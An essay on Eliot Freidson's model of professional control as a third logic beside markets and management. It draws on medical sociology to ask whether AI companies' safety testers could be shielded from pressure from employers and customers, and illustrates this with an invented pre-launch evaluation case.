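# Professionalism as a third logic beside markets and bureaucracy, and whether it could protect safety judgments in AI companies

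## Who can control expert work: customers, managers or the experts themselves?

In the sociology of work, professionalism means that the members of an occupation control their own work and make a living from it. Doctors, for example, mostly decide who may become a doctor, what counts as good treatment and which colleagues have practised badly. The American sociologist Eliot Freidson (1923–2005) was for years a leading critic of the power this control gives professions, but late in life he came to defend professionalism. His *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001) presents control by the occupation as a third way of organising work, as coherent as the free market or bureaucracy. A "logic" here is a consistent way of organising work, including who decides, on what grounds and for what rewards.

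*Policy, People, and the New Professional* (Duyvendak, Knijn and Kremer, 2006) treats Freidson's change of mind as the most striking sign of a wider shift among scholars. In the 1970s and 1980s, scholars attacked professionals as paternalistic and self-interested. By 2000, many of them worried instead that customers and managers had taken over decisions that only a trained person could make well.

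The worry is greatest when a company pays the people who judge whether its product is dangerous. Drug makers employ physicians to read trial data, and AI companies employ researchers to test whether new models could help someone do great harm. When these experts report a danger, someone has to decide whether to stop the product.

### Three pure models

Freidson had settled on control as his focus well before 2001. In *Theory and the Professions* (1989), he admitted that one could sort occupations in other ways, such as by their place in the labour market, and that the choice was arbitrary. He preferred to ask who determines what the work is and how it is done and evaluated.

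To compare the possible answers, he used ideal types, a term from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). "Ideal" here means "existing as an idea", not "desirable". A scholar builds an ideal type by exaggerating a few features of real arrangements and fitting them into one consistent picture. Weber, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, called the result a "utopia" that nobody will find anywhere in reality. An ideal type is still useful when no actual hospital or company matches it, as long as comparing a real case with it shows something important about the case.

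The market model goes back to Adam Smith. In the chapter on wages in *Wealth of Nations* (1776; AdamSmithWorks, *Book I, Chapter X*), he argued that in a society that leaves such things to take their own course, workers crowd into any trade that offers better terms than its neighbours and leave any that offers worse, until the advantages level out. Under market control, the pure form of the model, customers decide what work is done and judge it by what they will pay for. Kruse, Ligtenberg and colleagues (2020), in *How the logics of the market, bureaucracy, professionalism and care are reconciled*, point out that the model assumes buyers know best what they want and need no specialist to choose for them, an assumption that matters a good deal for expert work.

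The model of bureaucracy comes from Weber (1921), whose *Bureaucracy* describes offices with fixed duties, a firm order of superiors and subordinates, written files, full-time staff and general rules that an official can learn. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) adds appointment by qualification and performance, and an esprit de corps. Weber thought a bureaucracy had the same character whether its authority was called public or private, and he found the same pattern in large firms. In Freidson's scheme this becomes managerial control, under which executives in a hierarchy use rules and commands to decide what work is done.

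Weber's officials are experts too, since he says that modern office work usually requires thorough training. A company under purely managerial control might therefore hire the best safety researchers and listen to them attentively, but they would not have the final say on safety questions.

*Medicine and Law as Model Professions* (2013) gives one reason for wanting a third model. It argues that professions exist to deliver knowledge that society needs and outsiders cannot follow, in cases where private contracts and government regulation both fail to protect people. A patient cannot tell a good diagnosis from a confident one, and no regulator can write down in advance what every patient needs. Such work calls for discretion, meaning room to decide a case by trained judgment where no rule settles it. Under professional control, members of the occupation decide who may do its work, how it is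 done and whether it was done well. This needs a good deal of support, including schools and a protected labour market, but the central idea is that colleagues judge each other's work.

| | Market control | Managerial control | Professional control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the work | Customers, through what they will pay for | Executives, through fixed duties and commands | Members of the occupation |
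| Who judges it | Customers, who return or go elsewhere | A superior, against written rules | Fellow members |
| What knowledge counts | The customer's knowledge of what he or she wants | Expert training, applied within the organisation's rules | Formal theory, and the discretion to apply it |
| What a career looks like | Moves from job to job in search of better terms | Appointment and promotion within a hierarchy | Long training, a credential, then standing among colleagues |
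| What the worker is loyal to | His or her own income, and the buyer while the buyer pays | The office and its rules | The quality of the work and the public value it serves |

Each kind of control can go wrong in its own way, as examples from care work show. In the Netherlands, people who need care can receive a personal budget and hire a carer themselves. This is about as close to Smith's model as a welfare state comes. Duyvendak and colleagues report that home carers on these budgets missed contact with other professionals and had little chance to train. Their complaint makes sense, since no single client has much reason to pay to maintain an occupation's knowledge.

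Under managerial control, documenting work can crowd out doing it. The same book cites a finding that Dutch medical specialists spent 26 per cent of their time on forms and procedures, up from 6 per cent twenty-five years earlier. It also quotes a British social worker who recalled that the first question after a client's suicide was whether the file was up to date.

The weakness of professional control is that outsiders have trouble checking it. Freidson conceded in 1989 that professions rarely, if ever, perform as well as they claim.

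### Safety judgments and employed professionals

A safety judgment is an expert's conclusion on whether a product, plant or AI system is safe enough to build, release or keep running. It combines a finding, such as that a valve will fail at a certain pressure or that a model can write a certain attack, with a verdict on whether the resulting risk is acceptable. Experts have a much stronger claim to authority over the finding than over the verdict. Salloch (2016), in *Same same but different*, argued about German physicians' rules on assisted suicide that medical knowledge gives its holders no special authority in moral reasoning, and that professional bodies overstep when they settle such matters by themselves. Something similar probably holds for "safe enough", because how much danger the public should bear in return for a useful product is not a technical question. But whoever sets the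 acceptable level of risk needs an honest finding to compare with it, and a frightened or ambitious expert may distort the finding as readily as the verdict.

An employed professional owes duties to a profession and also works for an employer who can promote or dismiss them. Freidson observed in 1989 that salaried practice was far more common than solo practice in most professions, despite nostalgia for the doctor or lawyer alone in an office. How much control these employees have over their work depends on the employer. *Autonomy and Authority in Public Research Organisations* borrows a distinction from the sociologist W. Richard Scott. In an "autonomous" organisation, such as a hospital or university, leaders let professional staff set standards and make sure colleagues meet them. In a "heteronomous" one, such as a secondary school or social welfare agency, professionals work within an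 administrative framework and administrators supervise them.

Customers can put pressure on experts because they can leave. Some Dutch carers on personal budgets said that they acted against their own professional standards because the client might otherwise dismiss them. The pressure is greater when customers are wealthy. Freidson noted that where clients are few, organised and powerful they "call many of the shots", citing John Heinz and Edward Laumann's study of Chicago lawyers. The lawyers who served large corporations had the most money and prestige in the city's bar, but less power over their clients than neighbourhood lawyers had over theirs. By the same reasoning, an outside testing firm with three or four AI companies for clients has little power to resist them, however good its scientists are.

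Owners seldom need to give experts orders, because they set the budget and the date by which they expect revenue, and everyone below them can work out what a delay would cost. Freidson thought that the attacks on professions in his day endangered their independence more than their legal privileges. He used "independence" to mean the ability to resist when others want to use specialised knowledge to maximise profit and efficiency without also bringing its benefits to everyone in need.

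A line manager has smaller but more numerous means of control. The manager can appraise the expert's performance, choose their next assignment, and word the summary that goes to senior management, all without openly arguing about safety.

In practice, pressures from customers and managers overlap. *Health‐care professionals' experiences of patient participation among older patients in intermediate care* (Kvæl, Debesay and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 18 health-care professionals connected with three rehabilitation institutions in Oslo. The city's districts assess what an older patient needs and buy the service, and the institutions' staff deliver it with minimal influence on the decision. "The districts are the customer," one nurse said, although a district is also a public authority with procedures to follow. A coordinator who worked for one of the districts had a similar complaint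 about the hospitals. Once a hospital reports a patient ready for discharge, the district must find a place or pay by the day, and the coordinator said that some patients arrived in full delirium. The interviews show how a budget can override a judgment about a patient without anyone telling a clinician to change it, though 18 interviews are too few to show how common this is.

A shield is any rule or institution that stops owners, managers or customers from changing an expert's judgment or punishing the expert for it. Examples would be a legal ban on firing someone for an honest safety report, or a rule that only a qualified person may sign a certificate.

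### An invented case: two weeks before launch

The following case is invented. An AI company plans to release a new model in two weeks, and a large software firm has already ordered it. The company's six-person safety team tests whether the model could help an unskilled person break into a water utility's control systems. The model completes 27 of the test's 100 tasks, and the company's rule forbids releasing any model that completes more than 20.

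The test result could overstate or understate the model's ability. Eight of the tasks resemble exercises on a public website, and the model solved all eight, perhaps from memory. Without them, it solved 19 of 92, which is fewer than 20 tasks but just over 20 per cent. However, the team allowed the model one hour for each task, and a real attacker would have weeks. A proper retest would take five weeks. Five members of the team would accept a release with an extra filter on the model's answers, but the sixth, Ines, will not sign.

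Under pure market control, the buyers of the model decide. They show what they want through their orders and what they would pay extra for, such as a clean test result. If enough of them prefer to wait five weeks for a retest, the company waits. The people who drink the utility's water have no say because they are not buying anything. In a second market, the testers sell their judgments to the company. The company does not want the judgment Ines is offering, so it buys one from somebody else. She is not exactly punished, but she loses the work and, like Smith's workers, goes where the terms are better.

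Under managerial control, an executive decides using the evidence in the file, which consists of the rule, the score and a record that the team followed the test procedure. A score of 27 stops the release without anyone on the team having to be brave, a strength of rules that people who dislike bureaucracy tend to forget. Real AI companies publish rules of this general kind in safety frameworks, their policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. But the invented rule does not cover what to do about eight doubtful tasks, and the executive who has to interpret it also has a launch date to meet. Ines can appeal to a higher office, as Weber's model allows, but the appeal ends with whoever is at the top of the same company. If the decision is still to release, she can go along with it or ask for another post, and the company can dismiss her if she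 keeps refusing. If the model had scored 20, her worry about the one-hour limit would not have affected the result.

Under professional control, qualified testers, some of whom may work elsewhere, judge the matter. They ask whether it is sound practice to drop the eight tasks, what a one-hour limit hides and how well such filters have held up before. The score is one piece of evidence among several, and the reasoning has to satisfy other specialists. Ines may still lose, since five colleagues disagree with her and a panel of her peers might well find her overcautious. But the company cannot dismiss her for her answer, and it cannot turn to a more obliging tester outside the occupation, because nobody without the credential may sign. Her five colleagues also take a risk, because a tester who signs carelessly can lose the right to practise. The executives may still cancel the product for any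 reason, but they can no longer release it if the testers refuse. Everyone else has to trust that the testers are not covering for one another or enjoying a veto that burdens other people.

No real company runs on only one of these models. A company that sells AI systems has customers to please, owners to answer to and managers to run it, so it is already under market and managerial control when it hires a professional tester. *Interacting institutional logics in general dental practice* notes that several logics may exist in one field, though one usually dominates. Professions are far older and stronger in health care than in AI, yet even there, Martin, Armstrong and colleagues (2018), in *Realising the 'third logic' in contemporary health care*, noted calls for a "new" professionalism within systems that markets and managers dominate, and thought the form it might take was still unclear.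 This leaves open whether experts can control their own work inside a company organised by markets and managers.

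## What does Freidson's model of professional control contain, and why do its parts need each other?

Freidson made his name by attacking the professional independence that he later defended. When he began to write about doctors, around 1960, most American sociologists of medicine still followed Talcott Parsons, who had argued in 1939 that disinterestedness separated doctors from businessmen. Light and Levine (1988), in *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession*, complain that Parsons presented the profession's norms for how doctors should behave as a theory of how they do behave. Freidson wanted to know how anyone would check such a theory. He asked how long, specialised and theoretical training must be to distinguish a profession from other work, and how one would measure a doctor's devotion to service against a waiter's. He concluded that medicine was set apart by its dominance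 over its own sphere of work.

Freidson developed this argument in *Profession of Medicine* (1970), and one reviewer took him to be asking whether expertise was becoming "a mask for privilege and power". By dominance he meant doctors' freedom in their own work, their command over nurses and other health workers, the deference of patients and the power of medical institutions. This dominance let doctors practise where they wanted, which left millions of people with too little care. Doctors also did little to discipline one another. Society had given the profession as a whole the right to govern itself, and in return expected it to monitor the quality of its members' work. As Light and Levine summarise the charge, individual doctors then claimed the same autonomy for themselves and frustrated every attempt to monitor them.

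Strictly speaking, this was a failure of professional control, since a doctor whom no colleague can correct is under nobody's control. Freidson never came to defend that lack of control. In 1970 he also did not think that better people would solve the problem. His *Professional Dominance*, from the same period, argued that only a change in the settings where doctors worked, not educational reform, would make them more skilful or more humane.

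During the 1970s and 1980s, other sociologists argued that doctors were losing their dominance. Marie Haug predicted in 1973 that computers and better-educated patients would break the professions' monopoly on knowledge. John McKinlay and Joan Arches argued in 1985 that salaried jobs in large bureaucracies were turning doctors into something like factory workers. Freidson replied that medical knowledge was growing faster than patients could learn it, and that doctors who took orders were taking them from other doctors or under arrangements that other doctors had shaped. Light and Levine thought he had preserved his thesis by narrowing it, since by 1985 it covered little more than licensing and control over subordinate health workers.

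By 1989 Freidson was answering different critics, who wanted to strip the professions of their legal privileges, some of them through antitrust law. They held that "profession" was only a dignified name for a trade. Freidson called this position "not untenable", but objected that it left nothing to analyse except "crude, material self-interest exercised in an imaginary free market", so that everything else that mattered about an occupation re-entered the discussion unexamined.

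Freidson became a defender of professionalism only later. His 1989 sketch treats professionals' claim to care more about clients than about money as one of the arguments an occupation uses to win a monopoly. *Professionalism, the Third Logic* (Freidson, 2001) treats the same commitment as part of professionalism. In that book, he also defends credentials and monopolies as such, and accuses neoclassical economists and populists of obscuring their social value.

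Light and Levine remark that theories of the professions tend to follow the mood of their time. Parsons's theory suited an admiring public, and Freidson's attack suited the awe and resentment of the Vietnam years. His later defence of professionalism probably also reflects its period, when people had come to fear insurers and hospital managers. That doesn't settle whether the parts of his model do what he claimed.

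### The five parts

The opening part of the 2001 book builds the ideal type, and its five chapters correspond to the five parts of the model.

Professional work requires discretion based on theory. Crafts such as cabinetmaking also require a great deal of judgment, and in 1989 Freidson grouped the crafts with the professions before he separated them again. Craftsmen learn mostly through practice on the job, whereas professionals also need formal, abstract knowledge, which they get largely from books. Kruse and colleagues find that this part of the model rests on the beliefs that only people with the required training and experience can do the work, and that nobody can standardise it, rationalise it or turn it into a commodity. A new machine or a very good manual can weaken these beliefs.

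Jurisdiction is the set of tasks that only members of the occupation may perform or supervise. In the 1989 sketch, full control also requires that only members may evaluate the work, whether by law or by custom. Freidson distinguished occupational control from workers' control of industry, in which the employees together run the whole enterprise. An occupation controls only certain tasks. A profession of safety testers would therefore have no say over a company's prices, hiring of salespeople or choice of products, except where one of these required a tester's judgment.

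A labour-market shelter protects an occupation's jobs from people without its credential, though those inside may still compete with one another for the better positions. Freidson disagreed here with the legal scholar Richard Abel, who followed the sociologist Magali Larson in treating control over the number of practitioners as decisive. A profession that keeps its numbers down can charge more. Freidson gave less weight to how much professionals earn than to how secure their earnings are, and he thought this security came from reserving the work and its supervision for people with credentials, however many there are. His account is more useful to anyone who wants honest safety judgments, because it does not require the experts to be highly paid.

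Members of the occupation control its training, which takes place in institutions of higher education. Unlike crafts, professions have members who teach full-time. Because these teachers do not have to live by selling their services, they can do research and add to the profession's knowledge. According to *Markets vs. professions*, professional schools are the only institutional setting that professionals control, and the only one where their own standards of good work determine what people learn. Employers can still take part in training. *Sociological analysis of the training of neonatal nurses in Minas Gerais (2000-2001)*, which uses Freidson's model, examines a specialist course that a Brazilian university's nursing school set up with a hospital. The hospital's involvement is compatible with the model as long as nurses decide what a neonatal nurse has to know.

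The last part is an ideology. Freidson used the word for a set of beliefs that explains and justifies an arrangement, without implying that the beliefs are false. Professionals believe that doing good and useful work matters more than pay, and that quality matters more than efficiency. In Salloch's description of the ideal type, experts do good work for their own satisfaction and so serve the needs of both consumers and managers.

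### What fails when one part is missing

The parts form a loop. Theory justifies long training, training ends in a credential, and the credential decides who may enter the sheltered labor market. That shelter provides a secure living, which lets members put the work before the money, and their reputation for doing so persuades the public to let them keep their monopoly. We can test the loop by removing one part at a time while keeping the other four. Some of the examples will use Ines, the invented tester who would not sign.

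If a manual could settle every case on which testers now disagree, any manager could check Ines's work against it, and the company would have no reason to pay for her judgment. Something like this had begun in medicine by the late 1980s. Light and Levine describe computer systems that compared the practices of many doctors, defined the acceptable range and identified those who fell outside it. Doctors helped to write the programs, but the programs still let outsiders evaluate doctors' performance. This may well have made patients safer, but it weakened the claim that only a doctor can judge a doctor, and the other four parts of the model depend on that claim.

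An occupation can also keep its discretion but lose its theory and become a craft. Freidson noted that crafts must constantly defend their work against innovations and substitutes from outsiders. If only the companies that sell AI systems did research on how to test them, testers elsewhere would be in much the same position, because they would be applying methods that others had designed and could replace.

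If testers had no jurisdiction, the company would still have to hire qualified people for its testing jobs, and might pay them well. But it could let the product department decide what the test results meant, so Ines would have a secure job without the authority to interpret her own results.

Without the shelter, anyone can hold a tester's job. Even if only a tester may sign, the company can give the title to whoever will sign, so Ines keeps her authority only as long as she agrees with her employer.

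Control over training matters for a similar reason. A credential protects nobody if the company can issue it after its own two-week course. Companies can also influence training in milder ways. By the 2000s, drug companies were helping to pay for American doctors' continuing education, and critics within medicine objected that this served the companies' marketing. The doctors were just as qualified as before and still chose their own prescriptions, but the companies had helped decide what they knew about the drugs.

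An occupation that keeps the first four parts but drops the ideology is a cartel. American medicine in the 1980s was closer to this than its codes of ethics suggested. Light and Levine refer to millions of unnecessary procedures, prescriptions, operations and hospital stays, which led Congress and large corporations to seek controls on the spending doctors generated. The doctors had theory, jurisdiction, shelter and schools. They also had an official commitment to put the patient first, so the case shows what happens when members hold the ideology weakly rather than not at all. Service and self-interest have long gone together. Salloch traces professional organisation back to the medieval guilds, which controlled the quality of goods and the rules of apprenticeship, and thereby secured comfortable conditions and a good income for their members.

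In practice, the most common case is the opposite one, in which an occupation has a code of ethics but none of the other parts. A code is easy to adopt and doesn't require employers to give anything up. Freidson thought it "almost meaningless" to speak of serving the common good without specifying the conditions that make it possible, and he gave a reasonably secure income as an example. *Compromised Commons* (2004), which covers medicine and journalism among other fields, argues that competition has forced even virtuous and committed professionals to compromise their ethical standards.

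In an occupation without a shelter, an expert who refuses on principle loses the job and changes nothing, because the employer hires someone who doesn't hold that principle. Inside a shelter, the replacement has had the same training and answers to the same colleagues, so the refusal has some chance of succeeding. The expert who refused also loses less, because they can look for work elsewhere with a credential that still counts. How much less depends on how many other employers there are.

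### The state and the association

An occupation cannot establish professional control by itself. Freidson observed that occupations have no real power of their own, apart from the military, the police and "some criminal vocations". Other occupations have knowledge and skill, which influence people only if those people believe in their value. Professional control also prevents customers and executives from using whomever they please or judging the work by their own criteria. Somebody with power has to enforce these limits, usually the state.

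The state, in turn, cannot negotiate with scattered practitioners, so the occupation has to form an organised body. In the United States this is a private association, whose leaders speak for the whole occupation, including those who never joined. Such bodies make much the same arguments from one profession to another. They say that the work is unusually valuable, and dangerous in the wrong hands. They also say that it is so complex that laypeople can neither do it nor tell whether someone has done it well, so the market cannot protect them and they must trust the profession to do so.

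That last step raises the question of abuse, and Freidson read much of what professions do in public as an attempt to answer it. They write codes of ethics and promise to discipline offenders, and their leaders sometimes give speeches about high standards. Professions used to offer a recruit's family, religion, class, sex and race as proof of good character. More recently they have pointed to tests of competence and courses in ethics.

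In *The Professional Dominance Perspective Revisited* (1988), Wolinsky described the dependence on the state more strictly, writing that autonomy "is always a granted, legal process". The grant comes only if the public recognises that the occupation is oriented to service. The ideology of service is therefore both a guide to members' conduct and a condition of the monopoly. If an occupation becomes known for serving itself, the state has a reason to take the monopoly back.

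The history of German medicine shows how much a profession's control over its work depends on the state granting it. Salloch recounts that in the nineteenth century, German doctors were held back by the country's division into many principalities, their dependence on wealthy patients and a lack of reliable medical knowledge. They tended to present themselves as members of the educated middle class rather than as a distinct profession. After unification in 1871, the state kept wide control over medicine and medical education, and physicians' associations did not gain important rights to govern themselves until the twentieth century. Germany now has seventeen regional chambers of physicians, each of which can admonish, rebuke or fine its members under professional law.

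A state can also take the grant away. *The Position of the Soviet Physician* describes the loss of doctors' corporate autonomy in the Soviet Union as the "death knell" of the medical profession, if a profession means an association of practitioners with some political independence. Doctors still saw patients, but they had lost the collective power to influence laws, the number of medical students and the treatment of colleagues accused of misconduct.

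Even so, states seem to leave doctors free to decide what counts as scientifically acceptable practice. *Medical Personnel*, an encyclopedia entry on physicians, observes that this freedom appears to exist everywhere, while the profession's economic and political autonomy varies from country to country. Doctors may not control the terms of their work, such as pay, hours and budgets, but they control its content. The same freedom would give a safety expert only limited protection, because an employer can let testers choose their own methods and still use the terms of the work to limit what they can find, for example by giving them one week.

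Once an occupation has its privileges, it seldom loses them quickly. Freidson attributed this to the social standing of professionals, the caution of governments, any large society's need for a way to identify qualified people, and the difficulty of proving that a profession has fallen short. He wrote that sweeping changes had come only after revolutions, and that even then the privileges had returned in virtually every case. Soviet doctors are a better example of a profession losing its privileges after a revolution than of one regaining them.

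### Few clients or many

A profession can have state protection and a strong association and still take orders from the people who pay it. If its clients are few and powerful, they can dictate much of its work. Freidson added in 1989 that professionals decide most of their work themselves when their clients are numerous, unorganised and individually weak.

His evidence was the contrast between corporate and neighbourhood lawyers in Heinz and Laumann's *Chicago Lawyers* (1982). Both groups belonged to the same profession, so a licence and a code cannot explain the difference in their power over clients. The most successful lawyers in Chicago were not the most independent.

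Heinz and Laumann reported that corporate lawyers had less power over clients. Freidson inferred that these lawyers also had less room to decide how to practise, but he qualified this with "presumably". Some of a corporation's power over its lawyers may simply be that of an informed customer, since a corporation can understand and question legal advice in a way that a frightened tenant cannot. That explanation fails when the client has an interest in a particular answer and other people bear the risk.

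Freidson used the same argument to suggest that much of what people deplore as commercialism in the professions might come from giving in to clients' demands rather than from professionals' own greed. His second example was American doctors. Insurers and other third parties now paid many patients' bills, and had deliberately designed their payment rules to stimulate commercial behaviour. Patients were as numerous and unorganised as ever, but the payers had become large and organised, and doctors adapted to them.

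A law firm that displeases one corporation may have other clients to live on, but a salaried expert whose only client is the employer has no other source of income. The employer also sets the expert's tasks, writes the appraisal and decides on promotion, which no ordinary client can do, so it exerts the pressures of both the market and management. A hospital doctor is better placed, because the patient is a second party to whom the doctor owes something and who can complain. An engineer or an AI safety tester inside a company usually has no such party, because the people a failure would hurt are not clients and most of them do not know that the expert exists.

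Within the model, three things could make up for this. The first is a large number of employers who want the same credential, so that a professional can realistically leave. The supply of professionals matters too. According to Light and Levine, McKinlay and Arches argued that rapid growth in the supply of doctors had weakened doctors in the market and strengthened the bureaucrats who set their terms. The second is firm jurisdiction, which at least obliges the employer to get an answer from some member of the occupation. The third is supervision by colleagues, which Freidson relied on in the 1980s when he insisted that salaried doctors had doctors over them.

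Supervision by colleagues is probably the weakest of the three. Light and Levine distinguish the salaried doctor who treats patients from the medical director who supervises a large staff "with an eye to the bottom line". Both hold the same qualification, but the director answers for the budget. *Professionalism Is Redemption* (Terrell, 2025) cites the sociologists Kevin Leicht and Mary Fennell on a related tendency for the profession to divide into ranks as organisations employ more physicians. A supervisor who once did the work will understand an objection better than an outsider would, but may still overrule it for the same reasons an outsider would.

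Freidson complained in 1989 that scholars knew a reasonable amount about professional associations, schools and bodies of knowledge, but very little about how professionals actually work. Much of the information about their work was superficial, such as figures on staff numbers and incomes, and professionals dominated its interpretation despite their limited view and frequent conflicts of interest. Freidson wanted outsiders to observe professionals at work and interview them, because the whole case for protecting a profession's market rests on what its members do at work.

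### Ethical independence

The final chapter of the 2001 book is called "The Soul of Professionalism". In a passage that Terrell quotes, Freidson wrote that the main problem for the future of professionalism was "neither economic nor structural but cultural and ideological". He thought professions were most likely to lose the freedom to decide how their discipline should develop and to take responsibility for how others used it.

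Freidson worried less about privileges because he thought they were safe. He argued that the institutions that sustain professionalism are too useful to capital and the state for either to dismiss them. A company that hires a chemist wants some assurance that the applicant is a chemist, and a government that requires inspections needs qualified inspectors. But an employer can value a credential without wanting the independence that used to come with it. The five-part model could then survive in form, with its schools, licences and protected jobs in place, while its members apply their knowledge to whatever end the employer chooses.

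Two rival ideologies push in that direction. Consumerism is the belief that ordinary people can judge for themselves and don't need a specialist's permission. Managerialism is the belief that people with an advanced general education should direct specialists, because they can organise specialised work rationally and efficiently. On both views, expert knowledge should "serve rather than command", a phrase of Freidson's that Terrell quotes. If professionals come to believe this too, they can lose their independence even while licensing laws remain in place.

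American medicine partly fits Freidson's fear. In 1975 the US Supreme Court ruled that the professions were not exempt from antitrust law. The American Medical Association had told physicians to limit their professional income to payment for services they gave or supervised, and not to treat medicine as a commodity. It dropped the rule in 1980 out of concern about antitrust suits. Doctors kept the privileges of their licences, schools and protected jobs, but their association stopped telling them not to profit from the products they prescribed, much as Freidson would have expected. However, a court ruling and the cost of litigation removed this ethical restraint, and Freidson considered structural causes of that sort secondary. This suggests that he drew the line between the soul of a profession and its legal position too sharply.

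Because of this fear, he wanted professional schools and associations to keep setting the direction of their knowledge themselves, and to object when employers or governments put it to uses that enrich a few and leave out people who need it. In a passage Salloch quotes, he says these institutions exist for "learning, advancing, and practicing a body of specialized knowledge and skill". An individual employee can rarely risk objecting, but an association or a university faculty can, because no single employer pays it. Terrell warns that if medical societies concentrate on their members' finances and comfort, the public will see doctors as one more interest group and turn to regulation and market discipline.

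In 1970 Freidson held that experts should have autonomy in technical decisions, but that laypeople should have as much say as experts on moral questions. A profession can refuse to let its knowledge be used for some purpose, and explain the refusal in public, without claiming the right to decide what society should want.

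## Is professional control a separate logic or a mixture of the other two?

In arguing for the protection of professional independence, Freidson assumes that professional control differs in kind from control by markets or management. Several sociologists doubt this. Some argue that professionalism inside a large organisation is just a flattering name for management, and others that experts now mix professional and managerial work so much that the distinction is no longer useful. Others accept a third principle but think professions are only one example of it, and some count six or seven principles instead of three. If professionalism is only management renamed, a company that promises its safety experts professional control is not promising them any independence from management.

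### When the employer decides what "professional" means

The British sociologist Julia Evetts argues in *Professions in Turbulent Times* (2018) that the appeal of professionalism makes the word useful to employers. Armies invite recruits to "join the professionals", and companies put the word into mission statements and training manuals. Evetts distinguishes professionalism "from within", where an occupation uses the idea to win clients and bargain with the state, from professionalism "from above", where employers impose it. In her view, most service occupations today have the second kind. Staff welcome the label because it implies dedicated service, freedom to decide and better standing, but then find that the organisation sets their targets, reviews their performance and decides which solutions they may offer clients. Evetts calls this organisational professionalism, and contrasts it with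 occupational professionalism, in which practitioners and their associations control the work.

Organisational professionalism works because people who think of themselves as professionals supervise themselves. Evetts cites a 1999 study by Fournier of a large privatised service company. Staff there learned from appeals to professionalism which identities and conduct were appropriate, and this let the company govern them "at a distance". A manager doesn't need to order someone to drop an objection if that person already believes a true professional would drop it. In the invented case of the safety tester Ines, the company could avoid threats and tell her that professionals respect deadlines and stand by the team's decision. Her refusal to sign would then begin to look unprofessional even to her.

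Evetts's argument is a good reason to distrust the label, but it does little to weaken Freidson's model. Her claim that employers have taken over the language of professionalism depends on a clear idea of what they took it from, which is control by the occupation. Her distinction also suggests a practical test, which is to ask who can change the definition of good work. An employer that can rewrite it before the next launch has managerial control, whatever the staff call themselves. Under occupational control, the employer could change the definition only by persuading people it doesn't employ.

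Evetts qualifies her argument by allowing that organisational and occupational professionalism might reinforce each other, and she says that nobody has established a causal link between the organisational changes and a decline in professional values. She also credits personnel departments with helping most professionals by replacing informal patronage with open selection and appeals procedures. Eriksen and Andreassen (2025), in *Symposium: Professional Complexity and the Future Study of Professions*, still think she assumes too much conflict, because organisations depend on expertise and professionals depend on the tools and structures that organisations provide. This is true of most working days, but it doesn't tell us who prevails when they disagree, and the organisation can usually replace an expert more easily than the expert can find a new employer.

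Evetts also recalls that Terry Johnson and Magali Larson argued in the 1970s that professionalism is only an ideology that occupations use to keep competitors out of their market and raise their own pay and status. Freidson answered that the monopoly is real but useful, because some work of special value to the public requires discretion that neither customers nor managers can supervise.

### Experts who also manage

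Mirko Noordegraaf, a Dutch scholar of public administration, thinks that the pure professional is out of date. In *From "Pure" to "Hybrid" Professionalism* (2007), he described a public sector in which the classic professions were losing strength while public managers tried to become professionals themselves. In *Hybrid Professionalism and Beyond* (2016), he added that the same work now normally combined principles that seem to contradict each other, such as autonomy and control, or quality and efficiency. A senior surgeon who operates in the morning and allocates theatre time in the afternoon is a hybrid professional in this sense, and so is the head of a safety team who tests models and is also responsible for the team's budget.

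In 2020 Noordegraaf went further and argued that professionalism was shifting from "protective" to "connective". A protected professional decides alone and tolerates no interference, while a connected one shares decisions with clients, managers and other experts. He defended the idea a year later in Noordegraaf and Brock, *Protective and connective professionalism* (2021), claiming that "quality is secured in processes, and not by persons". His example is a university course, which is good because teachers, support staff, managers and students all contribute to it. This version of the argument most threatens the idea of a protected safety judgment, because if safety also comes out of a whole process, there seems little point in shielding one expert within it.

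Evidence that professional work mixes the logics in practice doesn't refute Freidson, however, because logics can be distinct and still occur together, and describing the mixture requires a separate concept for each. Alvehus, Avnoon and Oliver (2021), in *'It's complicated'*, point out that an ideal type follows from its assumptions and doesn't change because reality does. Freidson himself called the pure forms "pipe-dreams". Noordegraaf has since conceded that his contrast was too binary, and he welcomed the suggestion that protection and connection can go together. Oliver and Avnoon give the example of hospital doctors, who now work in teams with other professions, although medicine has kept its long exclusive training, its licences and its associations.

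Alvehus adds an explanation of why professional autonomy persists despite reports of its end going back at least to 1972. He argues that professionals comply with systems of control in ways that leave the core of their work hidden. In an accounting firm he studied, a new personnel system set out exactly which skills led to promotion. The accountants agreed that the system was important but showed their independence by getting round it. In consulting firms, staff under-report their hours out of loyalty to project managers and concern for their own careers. Everyone knows this, and management still uses the figures. Alvehus calls this "opaque transparency".

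This may explain why autonomy lasts, but it is an uncomfortable defence of it. If managers can't see how experts work, the public can't either, and this protects careless experts as well as conscientious ones. Other people can use a safety judgment only if they can find out what it was, so an expert who keeps her independence by being vague makes her judgments less useful to them.

Noordegraaf is surely right that no tester makes a product safe alone. But in every process somebody reports a result, and if that person is also responsible for keeping the project on schedule, deadline pressure may have influenced the result the others use. Honesty matters more in a shared decision than in a solitary one, because each participant relies on other people's findings.

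*A manager in the minds of doctors* (Kuhlmann, Burau and colleagues, 2013) suggests that how hybrids fare in practice depends partly on how their hospitals are organised. It compared one hospital in each of seven countries: Denmark, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. All were medium-sized or large and mainly public. In late 2011, experts on each country gathered documents and other expert information under common headings covering finance, quality and safety, and doctors' self-government. For each heading, they asked who was responsible and at what level of the hospital.

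In the Danish and Dutch hospitals, doctors and managers shared control of both costs and quality. The Danish hospital had a medical, a nursing and an administrative director at the top and repeated this arrangement at every level of management. So many people there had to account to one another that doctors had little room to act alone, but governments and hospital managers also found it harder to intervene on impulse. In the Greek, Polish and Portuguese hospitals, coordination was weak, and doctors' control tended to be strongest over quality, while the state or hospital management dominated costs. The Greek hospital had a fixed budget that left its departments little flexibility, and in Poland central controls increasingly extended to medical budgets. The German and Spanish hospitals fell in between, with doctors freer to make decisions about quality than about costs. The Spanish hospital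 had doctors-only boards alongside its general boards.

Kuhlmann and her co-authors conclude that scholars should stop treating management and medicine as contradictory logics, since doctors have adopted managerial thinking. Their findings don't quite require this conclusion. To describe the Greek hospital, the researchers still have to say that doctors controlled one thing and managers another, which is Freidson's distinction applied to two subjects within it.

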